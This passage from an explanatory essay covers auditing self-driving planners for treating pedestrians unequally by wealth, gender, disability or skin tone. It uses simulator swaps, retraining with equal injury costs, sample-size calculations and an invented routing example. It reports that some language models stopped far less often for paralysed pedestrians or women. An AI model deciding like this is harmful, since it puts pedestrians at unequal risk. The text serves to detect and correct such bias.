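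Three of the models nearly always stopped. Qwen-3, a small open model, was much less consistent. It stopped 92 percent of the time when the text didn't mention gender, 61 percent of the time for a woman, and 10 percent of the time for a pedestrian described as paralysed. Its decisions also differed significantly by wealth, but the paper doesn't give those stop rates, so the size and direction of the difference are unclear. With thousands of scenes, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, including one of half a percentage point for GPT-4o.

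Yoldas and colleagues also tested models on photographs, where they could not hold everything else fixed. They compared each model's stopping decisions with its own estimates of the pedestrian's traits. One model stopped for 7 percent of the people it labelled fair-skinned and none of those it labelled dark-skinned, but the streets in the two sets of photographs may also have differed.

These were general-purpose models answering questions, not planners controlling a car, and nobody had trained them on payouts. Any difference by wealth must have come from something else, probably associations in the text they learned from. The results therefore support an explanation for unequal driving that doesn't involve payouts. The models also tended to stop more often when they received no personal details, so withholding those details may be a partial remedy. That takes some work, because the software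 that wrote the scene descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being prompted to.

### Retraining the planner with equal injury costs

Suppose an auditor finds that a planner drives 3.0 kilometres an hour faster past a man in overalls than past the same man in a suit. The planner may have detected the man later when he wore overalls, or it may have copied human drivers in the training data who slowed down more for suits. Road design could explain a difference between locations. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) warns that a planner may learn to slow near a particular building because recorded drivers often did, and *CausalVAD* (2026) describes a similar false link between intersections and braking. If rich neighborhoods have more marked crossings, a planner could learn to drive slowly on streets that look rich.

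To isolate the effect of payouts, the company would train the planner again with the same data, design and settings, but replace each payout with a standard cost for that severity of injury. The auditor would then repeat the swap with both planners. If the new one still drives 1.8 kilometres an hour faster past the overalls, the part due to payouts is

$$(v_{\text{overalls}}-v_{\text{suit}})_{\text{payouts}} - (v_{\text{overalls}}-v_{\text{suit}})_{\text{equal costs}} = 3.0 - 1.8 = 1.2$$

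kilometres an hour. The remaining 1.8 has some other cause, which the auditor can look for with further checks.

| Possible cause | Further check | After retraining with equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection | Give the planner the person's true position along with the picture | Difference remains |
| Copied human habits | Compare the planner with recorded drivers in similar scenes | Difference remains |
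| Road design | Keep the street's appearance fixed and change only its coordinates | Difference remains |
| Payouts | Compare the difference with local payouts | Difference disappears |

Giving a planner the true positions of objects removes detection errors. PlanT 2.0, one of the models in *Fail2Drive*, receives these positions. It still failed completely at roadworks when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, so poor detection wasn't the cause. But a planner that receives only positions can't respond to clothes. An auditor who wants to test clothing has to supply the correct positions along with the images.

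For a fair comparison, the standard costs should have the same overall average as the payouts they replace. Otherwise, the retrained planner may simply drive more slowly everywhere. Training involves chance, so the company should train several copies of each version. If the planner learned by imitating an older one that had a payout penalty, the company must retrain the older one as well. Outsiders rarely have the data to do any of this, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

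### Forty-one runs or 49 billion miles

A simulator can settle the matter quickly because it measures speed directly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference Δ, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each version, where σ is the spread of speeds between runs. The delivery fleet drove about 6 percent faster in South, or 3.1 kilometres an hour at speeds around 50. If σ is 5, that takes 41 runs per version.

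Smaller effects take more runs to detect. In the fleet example, the coat alone changed the preferred speed in South by about 3 percent, which would take 160 runs per version to detect. Comparing two planners involves four averages instead of two, so isolating the effect of 1.2 kilometres an hour above would take about 545 runs in each of the four conditions. That is still practical in a simulator, but the scenes must give the planner a reason to react. Yang and colleagues could establish the effect of lighting on every planner with 14 frames, but estimated that confirming any useful response to danger would take between 57 and 1,326 frames for most of them. An auditor who tries 20 swaps should also expect about one false alarm, and so should repeat any positive result on new scenes.

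Waiting for deaths would be hopeless. If a fleet drives equally far in two places and one has *r* times the fatal risk of the other, the number of fatal crashes needed in total is about

$$N = \frac{4(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

For the fleet's 27 percent difference (1.2736 before rounding), *N* is about 536. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 and 1.19 in 2024. At those rates, 536 fatal crashes would take about 49 billion and 45 billion miles, respectively. Both distances are slight underestimates, because the rates count deaths and some crashes kill more than one person. Even the lower one is nearly 800 times the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study. If the auditor counted only pedestrians, who are fewer than one in five of those killed, the distance would be more than five times as long. A fleet safer than the average driver would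 have to drive even farther.

### Checking where the fleet drives

Swapping a pedestrian's coat in a test scene can't reveal that a fleet sends its through traffic down streets where victims' damages would likely be lower, because the planner chose the route before the scene began. To detect this, an auditor has to compare how much the fleet drives in each area and how much risk that creates per resident. The comparison must allow for demand, since some areas order more deliveries than others.

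In this invented example, North and South each have 20,000 residents. The neutral figures come from a route planner that gives every injury the same cost.

| Miles a year | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to local addresses | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Through traffic, neutral routing | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Through traffic, actual | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Actual total | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Actual miles per resident | 20 | 30 |

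In the raw totals, vans drive 50 percent more in South than in North. That understates the shift, because South orders fewer deliveries and would have had 18 percent less driving than North under neutral routing. If each mile in South also carries 27 percent more risk because the vans go faster, South residents face about 1.9 times the risk that North residents do. With neutral routing and equal risk per mile, they would face about 0.8 times the risk.

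The auditor can get the neutral figures by running the original route planner and an equal-cost version on the same list of past delivery requests. No vehicle has to drive the routes, so the auditor can compare thousands of them without waiting for a crash. The list should contain every request, including those the company refused. If the fleet had stopped serving part of North because injuries there were expensive, a list of only completed trips would make the missing deliveries look like low demand.
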